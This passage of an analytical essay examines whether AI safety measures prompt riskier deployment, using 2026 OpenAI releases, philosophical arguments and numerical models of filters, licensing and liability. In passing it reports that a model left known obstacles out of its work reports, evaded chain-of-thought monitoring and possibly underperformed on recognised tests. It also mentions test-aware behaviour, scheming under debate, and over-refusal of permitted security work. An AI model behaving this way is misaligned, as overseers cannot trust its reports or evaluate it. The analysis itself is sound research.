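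GPT-6.1's developer held back the finished model because it wasn't safe enough, something that didn't happen in the ChatGPT case. The decision shows that passing the alignment tests was more than a formality. But it doesn't rule out risk compensation, because a company that withholds a model over safety might well release it when somebody offers a better safeguard.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, the new model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Before using GPT-6.2 Astra more widely inside the company, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

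OpenAI released the new models even though they were worse than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. Zvi Mowshowitz's critical commentary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had given for withholding GPT-6.1, though the new model may still be a big improvement on that one.

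Another change in GPT-6.2 looks like risk compensation in reverse. Early tests showed that both new models were easier to trick than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests. Infobae reports that this left them less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. A developer that tightens its limits when protection gets worse may well loosen them when protection improves, which is the response safety researchers would need to worry about. This example doesn't show how large that response would be.

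### How much are these developers holding back?

The delays in 2026 were short. The public waited about two months for a Mythos-class model and 27 days after the first warning about Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. Each delay ended with the developer releasing a system about as capable as the one it had held back, or more capable. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

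These developers seem willing to delay a release but not to give it up for long. If so, a safeguard mainly changes when they release a system, as in Gan's model, where faster development offset only part of the safety gain.

There are two reasons not to conclude from these dates that restraint is weak. First, a short delay may only mean that the company fixed the problem quickly. If a developer was willing to wait two years for a safeguard but finished it in a month by assigning hundreds of engineers, outsiders would see the same delay as if it had been willing to wait only a month. Second, the public record is biased towards systems that were released. A company announces a launch and may explain a delay that customers have noticed, but it needn't mention a model it abandoned or a training run it never started.

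Competition could also change a company's willingness to wait for a safeguard from one month to the next. The company may wait while its rivals do, then stop when one of them launches. A few pauses in one year can't show how either developer would behave if it were about to lose to a competitor.

### When a safeguard is a condition of release

Company safety frameworks almost inevitably link safeguards to releases. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, and when a model reaches one, the company must have strong enough safeguards before it can go ahead. OpenAI approved Astra because it judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release, so a new safeguard can allow work to go ahead at any of the three stages.

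A framework is meant to hold back dangerous systems until they are safe enough. One that works will produce a delay, then a safeguard, then a release, but so will one that puts the company in the dangerous valley. With the earlier limits of 1% for society and 10% for the developer, a system with a 12% risk won't be released whichever limit the company applies. If a new technique cuts the risk to 5%, only a company applying its own limit will release the system, and it will say, perhaps sincerely, that the safeguards are now sufficient. Because the announcement doesn't say what level of risk counts as sufficient, outsiders can't tell from it which limit the company applied.

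The company also writes the standard it has to meet. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its models were approaching or reaching the Critical levels in the old version. There are good reasons to revise rules written before anyone had seen such a model, and OpenAI said it was adding safeguards. But when a company revises its standard just as a product is reaching the limits it set, outsiders can't easily tell whether the product became safe enough or the standard became easier to meet. A framework also covers only the dangers its writers recognise, so Dai's argument about overlooked problems applies here.

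### Data that would tell the readings apart

A company that releases a model after adding a safeguard may have waited until the risk was acceptable to society, waited only until the risk was acceptable to itself, or been willing to release the model anyway. Outsiders can seldom tell which, because they rarely see the situations in which these companies would behave differently.

| | Waits for society's limit | Waits for its own, looser limit | Would release anyway |
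|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard is three months late | Release is late | Release is late | Release is on time |
| The safeguard leaves the risk between the two limits | No release | Release | Release |
| Effect of an effective safeguard on total risk | May rise, but society gains overall | May rise, and society may lose | Falls |

Internal release plans would help most in working out what would have happened without a safeguard. If a company recorded its planned launch date and fallback plan before it knew whether the safeguard would work, an auditor could later check whether the launch date changed when the safeguard was delayed. Plans written afterwards are much weaker evidence, because everyone then knows what happened and has a reason to describe it as the cautious choice. Auditors would also need a list of every model that failed a test and what the company did next, to see how often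 a bad result stops a release. GPT-6.1 is one public example of such a failure.

An outsider can tell whether a company applies society's limit or its own only by estimating the risk that remains at release. That is difficult even with full access. On biological threats, OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and, deliberately or otherwise, did worse on them. OpenAI did find that the model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, though this doesn't prove that detection lowered its scores. If Mowshowitz is right, the tests would understate the model's risk, and a company could exceed society's limit while trying to respect it.

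Data on use would show how much of the safety gain is lost through extra use. OpenAI monitors every customer task in which Astra uses tools, so it should be able to count both those tasks and the serious flags. An assessor would still have to work out how much of any extra use the safeguard caused, since customers also respond to better performance and lower prices. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, which would probably increase its use even if its safety hadn't changed.

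The safeguard's effect would be easier to isolate if OpenAI loosened its limits for some randomly chosen customers before others and compared how much each group used the model and how many serious flags it produced. But that would measure only how customers respond. To see whether the safeguard also led OpenAI to build something more capable, an assessor would need the company's plans for its next training run from before and after the safeguard was ready.

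## Deciding which kinds of safety research the argument reaches

AI safety research includes training models to be more dependable, building filters, testing systems, and studying how they work inside. Risk compensation, in which developers respond to safer technology by taking more risks, may be a serious worry for some of this work and hardly matter for the rest. Another argument, however, counts against nearly all of it, whether or not developers respond this way.

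### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she fell. A fall now would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

They argue that AI may be in the same position. Their argument has four premises:

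1. A safety failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. If we adopt a safety measure, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't adopt the safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a very implausible conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

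In Trammell's argument, a developer builds more capable AI because safety work makes capability less risky. In the climber argument, AI becomes more powerful over time anyway, so a safety measure does harm by postponing the failure. Cappelen and colleagues exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments and locking the front door, because a lock doesn't help produce more dangerous burglars.

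### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups. They think the same obstacles stand in the way of all three.

An optimist denies that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer would not be enough, since a longer wait makes the first one worse. If there is no limit to the damage AI could do, safety has to come arbitrarily close to perfect. But every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, such as a programmer, a regulator or the switch that cuts the power, a problem called bottlenecking. A second problem, called the "perfection barrier", is that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while doing damage takes no precision. For example, hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting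 the board.

Cappelen and colleagues challenge the optimistic hope that powerful AI will supply the missing safety itself. They argue that even if AI's powers to protect and to harm grow at the same rate, the power to harm will sometimes get ahead for a while, and that the later this happens, the worse the disaster will be. They call this problem equilibrium fluctuation.

A mitigator accepts that AI will fail and tries to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. They doubt that mitigation could cope with a final catastrophe, because undoing damage takes even more precision than preventing it, and deaths cannot be undone at all. For example, it is easy to make ripples in a pond by throwing in a stone, but extremely hard to cancel them.

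Mitigation could also change when the failure happens. Suppose the harm from a failure grows with the square of the years before it happens, and AI would have failed in year 5, doing 25 units of harm. If mitigation moves the failure to either year 2 or year 8, with equal probability, the average date stays the same but expected harm rises to 34.

Cappelen and colleagues allow an exception. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall, so they might be a good idea overall. Some real safeguards also both encourage use and help when something goes wrong. For example, OpenAI's Control Room made the company more willing to use GPT-6.2 Astra internally, but it can also stop the model in the middle of a task.

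Holists also consider what happens after the first failure. Some expect people to learn from it, perhaps more from a serious failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb, and that organisations may learn too slowly to keep up. Other holists think the benefits of AI before the catastrophe could outweigh the catastrophe itself. Cappelen and colleagues consider this far too speculative, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

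The last kind of holist thinks it is too late to prevent an AI catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist will destroy a town of 30,000 people and a city of 400,000 whatever anyone does. We should still save the village of 2,000 that he plans to attack first, even though his first attack will then be bigger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be so sure of an AI catastrophe, and that a small disaster might prompt people to prevent a larger one. They add that AI that seems safe may attract more funding and bring the catastrophe sooner, so here the argument does rely on how people respond to safer technology.

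### Is failure inevitable?

The plausibility of the first premise depends on what counts as failure. Over a long enough period, an AI accident that kills 10,000 people may well be close to certain. But humanity would survive it and could respond, so we can infer little about humanity's eventual fate from the size of the first such accident. If failure means the end of humanity, only the first failure matters, but it is much harder to argue that one is certain to happen.

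Two of the three philosophers later wrote a paper that treats survival as a real possibility. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

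Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise serious difficulties for each. But when one critic defended the prospects for alignment, they replied that none of these difficulties proves that alignment will fail.

An example shows how much certainty the climber argument requires. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of failing each year, and a safety measure cuts this to 10%. A failure in the first year does 1 unit of harm, a failure in the second year does 2, and so on. Only the first failure counts. The danger may also end after some years if researchers solve the problem or governments ban further development.

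| How long the danger lasts | Chance of failure without the measure | Chance of failure with it | Expected harm without the measure | Expected harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 67% | 41% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 89% | 65% | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 20 years | 99% | 88% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| For ever | 100% | 100% | 5 | 10 |

The argument still holds when failure is not quite certain, since the measure does harm even when it leaves an 88% chance of failure. But if the danger lasts ten years, the measure helps, even though failure remains more likely than not. With these numbers, the argument fails once the measure brings the overall chance of failure below about 73%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely but not nearly certain therefore has no reason to withhold the measure.

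The second premise also has limits. Cappelen and colleagues note that once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher adds no further harm. They think AI may be different, since it could do worse things than kill everyone. But if harm stops growing at 3 units and the danger lasts forever, the measure raises expected harm only from 2.44 to 2.71, instead of doubling it. People also get five more years on average before the failure, which could easily outweigh the added harm.

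In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) support the idea that more capable systems do more harm. They prove that, under certain conditions, an AI pursuing a fixed goal tends to cause a catastrophe once it is capable enough. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence. But they also find that limiting capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

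The third premise fails for any measure that slows the development of more powerful AI. For example, a bad test result that delays a more powerful system may postpone the first failure, but AI need not be more powerful when that failure comes.

### Would the argument count against all alignment work?

A common objection to arguments of this kind is that if fixing one flaw only leads to a worse failure, and some dangerous flaw will always remain, then no alignment work is ever worth doing. Exempting door locks and surgical instruments from the argument doesn't answer this objection, because the exemption covers safety work in other fields but not in AI.

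Even people who warn about the dangers of alignment methods seldom call for a halt to alignment research. *Position* (2026) warns that these methods could give censors a toolkit, but it rejects a halt, citing reported suicides connected with poorly aligned language models and the much greater harm that autonomous systems could do.

A milder view is that researchers should weigh risk compensation heavily when they choose what to work on. Defenders of current research answer that engineers in other fields mostly ignored risk compensation and still made the world safer. They also doubt that safety research does much to reassure anyone. They expect companies would develop new capabilities at about the same speed if all work on building safe AI stopped today.

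Those who worry more about risk compensation think AI is different from road safety. Developers can build AI systems without understanding them, which makes false confidence more likely, and a single failure could be impossible to recover from. These points explain why a large compensation effect would be worse in AI, but they don't show that the effect will be large. That depends on whether anyone would have waited to deploy if the safer techniques didn't exist.

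Both sides can agree on all this and still disagree about whether the race to build AI is inevitable and what technical work can achieve without political agreement. If good techniques reduce the risk even while companies race, they justify a small loss of caution. If catastrophe is nearly certain unless governments and companies coordinate, then anything that weakens their will to coordinate does harm, and most attempts to build safer AI seem likely to raise overall risk by making deployment more attractive.

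### Conditions under which safety research does harm

The argument's scope depends largely on whether safety comes in degrees. Nobody will buy a cleaning robot that sometimes kills babies, so its maker has to solve that problem before selling it. The solution does some good if it also makes the robot somewhat safer in other ways. But if the worst danger appears only in far more capable systems and needs a completely different solution, fixing the robot produces profits that fund its successors without reducing that danger.

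Suppose researchers have done a tenth of the work needed for safe AI, and a new project takes them to a fifth. If safety is all or nothing, the chance that a system is safe might rise only from 1% to 2%. If the project also raises the chance of deployment from 10% to 20%, the total risk of deploying an unsafe system almost doubles, from 9.9% to 19.6%.

Gradual progress doesn't necessarily prevent this. If each tenth of the work removes a tenth of the harm, a deployed system does 80 units of harm instead of 90, but expected harm still rises from 9 to 16 because deployment has doubled. The main advantage of gradual progress is that people can learn from less serious failures how much danger remains.

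As with RLHF, it also matters who would do the research otherwise. Companies have less reason to pay for theory about systems that don't exist yet than for fixes to their own chatbots, so outside researchers make more difference, good or bad, to theoretical work. Stopping a research programme can be very hard once people earn their living from it. That is a reason to doubt the argument that all of this research should continue while its value is uncertain because a programme is easier to stop than to start.

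Safety research can also raise overall risk by slowing down careful companies more than reckless ones. Without regulation, careful developers adopt new safeguards, which take time and computing power, and fall behind reckless developers who ignore them. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to lead the race. The careful company has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads, and the reckless one has a 20% chance, so the overall risk is 12.5%. A new safeguard cuts the careful company's risk to 3% but slows it down so much that its chance of leading falls to 30%. The overall risk rises to 14.9%. If a law makes both companies use the safeguard, they are equally likely to lead again. If the safeguard also cuts the reckless company's risk to 12%, the overall risk falls to 7.5%.

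This is almost the reverse of risk compensation, because the safeguard does harm by making deployment harder for the company that adopts it. The weakest step is assuming that safeguards make a company lose its lead. In the example, overall risk rises only if the careful company's chance of leading falls below 44%. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and it released GPT-6 Astra shortly after one of them. People who make this argument conclude that funders should put much more money into advocacy and regulation.

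*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to combine safety research with restraint. If companies develop AI twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it.

Some AI researchers argue more generally that whether any technical field is helpful depends on who uses its results. An obedient AI system will help a user write the code for a dangerous system, and a truthful one will answer that user's questions. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are building, so they can build it faster. On this view, advances in alignment almost always speed up AI development, because companies quickly adopt any better way of making a system do what they want.

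Faster development isn't always bad, even on this view. An early release can help the public understand what AI can do, and a long delay could let computing power accumulate until someone makes a sudden leap in capability. Researchers therefore have to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them, and calling the work "safety" or "alignment" doesn't answer either question.

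Some techniques can still be more likely to help than to hurt. If the main danger is AI that nobody can control, obedient AI makes the world safer on average, even though some owners will misuse it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) suggests that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of whether the technique would help irresponsible or malicious people misuse AI.

### Sorting research by its effect on deployment

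One way to judge how far risk compensation threatens a piece of research is to ask what the research changes for a developer deciding whether to deploy a system. It may let the developer have more capability at the same risk, which is the effect Trammell describes. It may improve a system that the developer was going to deploy anyway. Or it may show the developer how dangerous the system is.

| Kind of research | Makes high capability cheaper? | Makes planned systems safer? | Informs the decision? |
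|---|---|---|---|
| Training for dependability | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Filters against misuse | If fear of misuse is delaying a release | Yes | Little |
| Interpretability | Sometimes | Indirectly | Yes |
| Evaluations and demonstrations of failure | Rarely | Indirectly | Yes |
| Methods for far more capable systems | Yes, if they work | Little | Sometimes |
| Safer overall designs | Yes, for new users | By replacing riskier designs | Little |

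*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) draws part of the same distinction. Safety research can make useful capabilities easier to use, for example by ensuring that systems follow instructions, or it can directly limit dangerous capabilities, for example with safeguards against misuse.

### Training and filters

Training that makes a system more dependable does the most to make capability easier to obtain, so RLHF is the usual example. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a more recent method, gives safety training to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, using material the models generate themselves. The paper lists lower computing costs and easier access to safety training among the benefits, and a false sense of security among the risks.

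Researchers call what a developer gives up by using a safer method the "safety tax". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that developers have more reason to avoid this tax the higher it is, so they would not adopt a proposal to build nothing beyond the AI of 2010. A method with a low safety tax is more likely to reach systems that developers would have released without it, where it does good. But it also removes an obstacle for a developer that was holding a system back until it could make the system safer without giving up too much.

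Training can also make a system too obedient. *Misalignment or misuse?* suggests looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving the owner fine control over the system's behaviour, because such control could also help someone planning a catastrophe. These methods would probably do less to make a product attractive, so developers would have less reason to adopt them.

Filters against misuse target one kind of danger, so a developer that releases a system because of a filter may expose people to others. Suppose a system, if released, would have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse and a 2% chance of causing one through its own misaligned behaviour. A filter cuts the misuse figure to 0.4%, and the chance of release rises from 30% to 90%. The overall risk from misuse falls from 1.2% to 0.36%, but the risk from misalignment, which the filter doesn't address, triples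 from 0.6% to 1.8%. Total risk rises from 1.8% to about 2.2%.

Researchers may also have to create something dangerous to build a safeguard. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a method for giving safe answers to harmful requests that uses model components trained on unsafe material. The researchers decided not to release those components. A company using a similar method would also have to protect its own unsafe components from theft.

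Developers often combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* warns that different techniques may share a weakness and fail together. If three safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. If a shared weakness defeats all three in 5% of cases, the combined failure rate is about 50 times higher. A developer that assumes the safeguards fail independently may deploy a system it would have withheld if it had known the true rate.

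### Interpretability, evaluations and demonstrations

Interpretability can correct a misleading test result and so give a developer more reason to delay deployment. Researchers testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour first measured a rate of 0%. When they suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to 8%.

The same tools can make it easier to build more capable models, as when interpretability research inspired Poli and colleagues' new architecture. They can also create false confidence, because retraining a model until the tools no longer detect a problem may hide the problem instead of removing it.

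Evaluations do harm mainly when they reassure people too much. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says the science of testing advanced AI is still young and that people often discover unexpected capabilities after deployment. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and found that its main claim went further than its evidence. A developer that relies on the broader claim when deploying takes a risk that the tests never covered.

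*Against racing to AGI* points out that much safety research consists of assessing risks, and that this work loses value when companies race. An evaluation does little good if the company will release its model whatever the result.

Demonstrations of failure can make people more willing to act. *AI Survival Stories* considers how accidents might lead to a ban on developing more powerful AI. An accident is more likely to have this effect if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no small change to the system would have prevented it. Even then it may not be enough, since air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill more than a million, and neither has led to a general ban. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues stress that they want people to be ready to act after an accident and do not support causing one. They also think a near miss might be enough,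 and a staged demonstration could work the same way without hurting anyone.

This gives demonstrations an advantage over quick fixes. A failure is less likely to change policy if the developer can present it as a bug it has already repaired. But the effect of a demonstration also depends on who sees it. When researchers publicly show that anyone can strip the safeguards from a freely available model, they warn regulators. If only an unscrupulous company knows the method, that company gets a model without safeguards and no regulator is warned. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

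### Methods for far more capable systems

Some researchers are working on ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. In one method, called debate, AI systems argue about a question and a human judges the result. Researchers hope the judge can tell which system has won even when she couldn't have found the answer alone.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could use debate to justify deploying an AI system. It argues in part that the system doesn't have to be right every time, as long as a few wrong answers couldn't lead to an unacceptable outcome. Suppose a system answers 10,000 research questions and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The ten wrong answers may only waste some time if other scientists check its work, but the same error rate is far too high if a single wrong answer could cause a disaster. The sketch also considers the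 possibility that a scheming system would make its harmful errors exactly where the human judges couldn't catch them.

Such a method does little for current products. It mainly makes future systems usable at capability levels that would otherwise be too dangerous, so Trammell's argument applies to it directly. It could backfire if a developer justifies using a system for low-stakes research and then gives it a job where one mistake can be fatal. Even if the method doesn't work, it could convince careful people to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back.

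Avoiding methods that work only moderately well isn't necessarily safer, because they could still prevent a catastrophe if companies are going to build these systems anyway. Attempts to prove strong guarantees can be useful even when they fail, as can research on jailbreaks. Work on debate would be less likely to cause false confidence if researchers put as much effort into finding out when debate fails as into improving its scores.

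### Safer designs

Engineers can sometimes avoid a hazard altogether instead of adding protection against it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that this is the better approach and that AI researchers neglect it. One proposal is Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own or acting independently to bring about results.

If such a design competes with existing systems, its effect depends on how many users switch. Suppose it is a tenth as dangerous as an ordinary AI agent. Each user who switches cuts the risk from one agent by nine-tenths, and each new user adds a tenth of an ordinary agent's risk. As with snus, total risk rises only if the design attracts more than nine new users for every one who switches. Many organisations already use AI agents, so switching could remove a lot of existing risk.

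AI companies will switch from a dangerous design to a harmless one only if the harmless one is useful enough. *AI Survival Stories* describes a scenario in which very intelligent systems leave the Earth without harming anyone, and predicts that AI companies would go back to work on systems they could exploit. A non-agentic system would have to answer questions well enough that companies didn't feel they also needed an agent.

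Users could also turn the safer design back into a dangerous one. Someone could repeatedly ask a non-agentic system which action would best achieve a goal and have ordinary software carry out each answer. The combination would behave much like an agent, but without the safeguards a careful developer would have built into one. A company could also ask the system how to design a more powerful agent. Before counting on a safer design to reduce risk, an assessor should find out whether its developer can prevent these uses and whether customers would accept the restrictions.

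## Assessing one technique from start to finish and choosing countermeasures

Suppose researchers have built a filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI system. If the developer releases the system, the chance of catastrophe is 4% without the filter and 2% with it. The developer hasn't decided whether to release, and the researchers want to know whether giving the developer the filter would reduce the danger. These figures are hypothetical, but the steps would be the same with real ones.

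She first estimates what the developer would do without the filter. If she thinks the developer is 60% likely to release the system anyway, total risk is 60% of 4%, or 2.4%. If the filter raises the chance of release to 90%, total risk becomes 90% of 2%, or 1.8%. The filter lowers total risk, but the higher chance of release cancels half of the reduction, because total risk would have fallen to 1.2% if the chance of release had stayed at 60%.

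If fear held the developer back more, so that release without the filter was only 20% likely, the same filter would raise total risk from 0.8% to 1.8%, more than doubling it. The filter would leave total risk unchanged if release without it was 45% likely, because 45% of 4% is also 1.8%.

The developer may also respond by building a more powerful system and shipping that instead. In the last column of the table, this system has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe even with the filter.

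| Chance of release without the filter | Total risk without the filter | With the filter, same system | With the filter, stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 45% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.7% |

With the stronger system, the 60% case changes from a success to a failure, and the break-even point rises to 67.5%. An assessor who isn't sure which system the developer would ship can still expect the filter to help in the 60% case, as long as the chance of the developer shipping the stronger one is below two-thirds.

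### Adding a rival and a delay

Suppose a rival will release a similar system whatever the developer does, with its own 4% chance of catastrophe. If the rival ignores the filter, its system adds about four percentage points to the total whether or not the developer uses the filter, so the comparison hardly changes. If the rival adopts the filter, the combined risk in the 20% case falls from about 4.8% to 3.8%, so the filter now reduces risk instead of raising it. Even if the developer then ships the stronger system, the combined risk is still slightly below where it started.

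The rival might instead hurry because the developer has released. In the 60% case, the filter lowers risk by 0.6 percentage points and makes release 30 percentage points more likely. That reduction disappears if the rival doesn't use the filter and the developer's release adds more than two percentage points to the rival's own risk.

To see the effect of delay, suppose the percentages are yearly risks and the developer needs two years to build the stronger system. In the 60% case, the filter lowers risk by 0.6 points in each of those years and then raises it by 0.3 points a year. The increase takes another four years to cancel the earlier reduction, and by then someone may have invented a better safeguard. In the 20% case, if the developer takes a year to change its release plans, the filter lowers risk by 0.4 points in that year and then raises it by one point a year, which cancels the reduction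 within five months.

### Which estimate decides the answer

The chance of release without the filter matters most. A filter that halves the danger can't raise total risk, by the ratio test, if that chance was already at least 50%. An assessor who is confident that it was can ignore the developer's response to the filter, unless she expects the developer to respond by releasing a stronger system. If she can't decide whether the chance without the filter is 20% or 80%, and expects 90% with it either way, she can use the average of 50%. The filter then lowers total risk slightly, from 2% to 1.8%.

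She could easily overestimate the risk the filter adds. A company may truthfully say it won't release the system without the filter, but if it would have built a cruder one within a few months, the system was almost certain to come out. If she treats that delay as a refusal, she will put the chance of release without this filter at 20% when it should be close to 100%. She might also blame the filter for a stronger system that was coming anyway, and that the filter probably made safer.

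Looking only at total risk can mislead her in the same direction, because it leaves out the good done by a release that goes well. In the 20% case, the filter raises total risk from 0.8% to 1.8%. But if society would accept any risk up to 3%, releasing the system is worthwhile at 2% but not at 4%, so the filter leaves society better off. It makes society worse off only if society's limit is below about 1.4%.

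She could also be too reassured, because testers usually try a filter against attacks they already know. If the true chance of catastrophe with the filter is 3% instead of 2%, total risk in the 60% case rises to 2.7%, and the filter backfires even though the developer has built nothing new.

### Bringing the developer's limit closer to society's

Suppose the developer gains 3 from a successful release and loses 97 in a catastrophe, so it accepts a risk of up to 3%. Society accepts only 1%. The filter cuts the risk from 4% to 2%, so the developer releases a system it would otherwise have shelved. The system is now in the dangerous valley, the range of risk that the developer accepts and society does not.

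A licence would let a regulator apply society's limit instead. At 1%, the regulator would refuse the system with or without the filter, and the developer would have to keep improving it. Guest and colleagues expect a government's incentives to be closer to society's, partly because it gains less from any one release than the developer does. But licensing delays releases, and a regulator that gets the blame for accidents but no credit for benefits may refuse systems that society would want. Detailed rules can also go out of date quickly, which is one reason the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends first requiring developers to disclose their safety practices.

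As of late November 2026, no American law makes developers of advanced AI wait for this kind of approval. *United States* (Tam, 2026) describes bills in Congress that would require audits, tests before deployment and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but Congress has passed none of them. California has come closest. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom has drafted legislation and wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office.

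Liability makes a catastrophe cost the developer more. To lower the developer's risk limit from 3% to 1%, the courts would have to raise its loss from 97 to 297. But no company can pay more than it owns, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Liability is therefore better suited to serious but survivable accidents. Heavy liability can also make a developer shelve a useful system if customers receive most of the benefit.

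A current lawsuit will test how far existing law reaches. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, the first suit by a state over these cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws and alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off its models during training and experiments. OpenAI told NPR, in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI developer had found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the state wins, developers could face liability for what their systems do before release. That would help with the second valley, at the point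 where a company decides whether to train a system.

The penalties in the newest state laws are too small to change anyone's risk limit much. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as not reporting an incident or not following its own safety framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation more than 400,000 times the larger penalty. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

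### Sharing windfall profits

A developer's limit also falls if the developer stands to gain less. In the example, giving away about two-thirds of the gain would lower the limit from 3% to 1%. Under a windfall clause, companies pledge in advance to give good causes a set share of any enormous profits from AI. Ordinary releases would not trigger the pledge, so it matters mainly for systems that could transform the economy.

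Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a pledge to an existing model of an AI race. Each firm gives up some speed for safety, the fastest wins, and a disaster destroys the value of the prize for everyone. Let $\Delta$ be the leader's advantage in capability over the next firm and $e$ be how bad losing is for a firm, on a scale where a disaster is 1. When the firms know each other's capabilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. If firms pledge a share $\tau$ of the prize to causes whose value to them falls short of the full prize by $h$ on the same scale, the chance becomes

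$$\frac{\Delta}{e}\times\frac{1-\tau h}{1-\tau},$$

again up to a maximum of 1.

With $\Delta=0.2$ and $e=0.5$, the winner is only 40% safe. If $h=0.2$, pledging half of the prize raises that to 72%. Pledging about 65% makes the winner completely safe and raises its expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.87, because a certain smaller prize is worth more than a larger one that it will probably destroy. Bova and colleagues find that firms usually have more reason to join such a pledge as the race becomes more dangerous.

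The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues also recognise that a company rich enough to owe the money might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to collect it. Their model assumes that any firm can achieve complete safety by going slowly, whereas real developers may not know how to achieve it at any speed.

A windfall clause makes defeat less painful, which could lower the risk of a race but also make companies more likely to respond badly to a filter like the one in the example. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states on better terms held back more, so they had more restraint to lose when a half-finished safety technique became available.

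### Stopping developers from spending the gain

A cap on capability prevents the developer from using the filter to justify a stronger system. In the example, the cap keeps total risk at 1.8% instead of 2.7%. With the cap in place, the filter lowers total risk in the 60% case but still raises it in the 20% case.

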